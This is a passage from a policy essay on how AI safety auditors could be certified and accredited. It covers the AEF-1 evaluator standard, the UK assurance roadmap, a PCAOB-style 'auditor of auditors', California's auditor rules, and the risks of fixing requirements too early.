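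Auditors with limited training are better suited to certification than to most AI safety work, because certification consists largely of checking conformity to a standard and has an established system of supervision. But customers may mistake a certificate for a judgement that the company's practices are adequate. Surgeons and patients could easily have made this mistake about the breast implant maker PIP, whose quality system was certified.

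#### Standards for evaluators and a future profession

AEF-1 is a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, the group behind the September letter on embedded evaluators. It sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in third-party evaluations. Its main use is in negotiation, where evaluators offered a poor contract can point to terms that others in the field regard as the minimum. Readers can learn from a report that meets AEF-1 what conditions the evaluators worked under, but they still need to find out how skilled the evaluators are.

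The UK government wants to build a profession of AI assurance. In a September 2025 roadmap, it planned to convene a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics and then a skills framework, which could later support certification or registration of individuals. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. Defining the skills before certifying people is sensible. The framework will be most useful if it lists skills an examiner can test, such as finding a test record whose settings differ from those of the released model, rather than ones too vague to mark, such as "understands AI evaluation".

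### The case for accreditation and an auditor of auditors

A hospital that buys an AI model cannot judge the people who audited it, and has little reason to spend heavily on testing them. If a good seeded-fault test cost $200,000 to build and check, no single hospital would pay for it. If an accreditation body built the test and 50 audit firms split the cost, each would pay $4,000, and all their clients could use the results. A central body could also more easily keep the answers secret and replace the faults regularly.

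Accreditation can also permit an auditor to do some jobs and not others. A general auditor who reliably finds outdated signatures could be endorsed to check records but not to approve a hacking test. This would make it harder for a firm to win a contract on its best specialist's reputation and then send someone else. Brundage and colleagues propose a programme of tiered certification that could include such a rule.

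Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, to check how auditors behave with real clients. The government would give final approval to its standards, but the body could change its methods as quickly as the private sector does. They also suggest legally protecting auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practice, which would give auditors a reason to cooperate.

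California already has some of what a body overseeing auditors would need. Registered auditors will have to keep their files for ten years, and the agency can remove those who break the rules. California still lacks a requirement to re-examine some of their audits even when nobody has complained.

The PCAOB also shows the risk of relying on one such body, because its leadership and priorities changed quickly in 2025 and 2026. A law could protect a similar body for AI by guaranteeing its budget for several years and requiring it to publish the results of repeated audits, whoever is in charge. The body should also publish how it chooses those audits, because a new board could otherwise get better results by picking easier cases.

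### The case against fixing requirements early

The strongest argument for waiting is that nobody yet knows how to do some of this work well. If a law had required AAL-4 audits in January 2026, when Brundage and colleagues judged them not yet feasible, developers and auditors would have had to break the law or call a weaker audit AAL-4. A law that prescribed a particular hacking test would have a similar problem, because the test may become outdated within months as models improve, while auditors would still be legally obliged to run it. National Law Review similarly suggests that a duty to have effective controls and independent testing may stay useful longer than exact rules for building a model.

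Strict entry requirements would also shrink a field that already has too few people. Suppose ten developers each need one audit a year, and 20 teams offer to do the work. If only four teams pass a demanding test and each can do two audits a year, two developers go without. Those two must then wait, be exempted, or be audited by a team that failed. Letting the other 16 teams check records under the supervision of a team that passed helps, because the specialists can then cover more developers.

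Large firms would find the requirements easier to meet. If accreditation costs $250,000 a year in fees, paperwork and staff time, a small non-profit that does two audits a year at $500,000 each would spend a quarter of its income on it. A consultancy that does 50 such audits would spend 1%. The requirements could therefore help the consultancy, which has a compliance department, even if the non-profit has better evaluators. Established firms could also use their seats on standards committees to require the procedures they already follow. California's separate route for accountants may help established firms in this way, although it also spares accountants from proving the same thing twice.

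These objections are much stronger against some requirements than others. It would be premature to set a legal pass mark for judging whether safety practices are adequate, because specialists still disagree about the answers. But an examiner can already score auditors on how accurately they compare signature dates with release dates, and a firm that fails has no good claim to a licence for checking records.

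A regulator could first require every audit firm to take the same record-checking test and publish its score, false alarms and margin of error, without setting a minimum score. Clients would learn which firms to avoid for that work, and the regulator would learn what score a competent firm can reach before setting a pass mark. To keep small firms in the field, the regulator could charge them by the number of audits they do. It could also let a new firm work under a provisional licence for its first two years if an accredited firm repeats part of every audit.

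Some requirements carry little risk even now because auditors can meet them however evaluation methods change. These include keeping their files and disclosing who did the work, what they could not examine and who paid them. AB 1405 already covers much of this. California's next opportunity is the IVO criteria due in May 2027. The agency could ask each applicant to include the results of a blind test among its qualifications. SB 813 already requires applicants to demonstrate competence, so the agency would only have to decide what counts as a demonstration.
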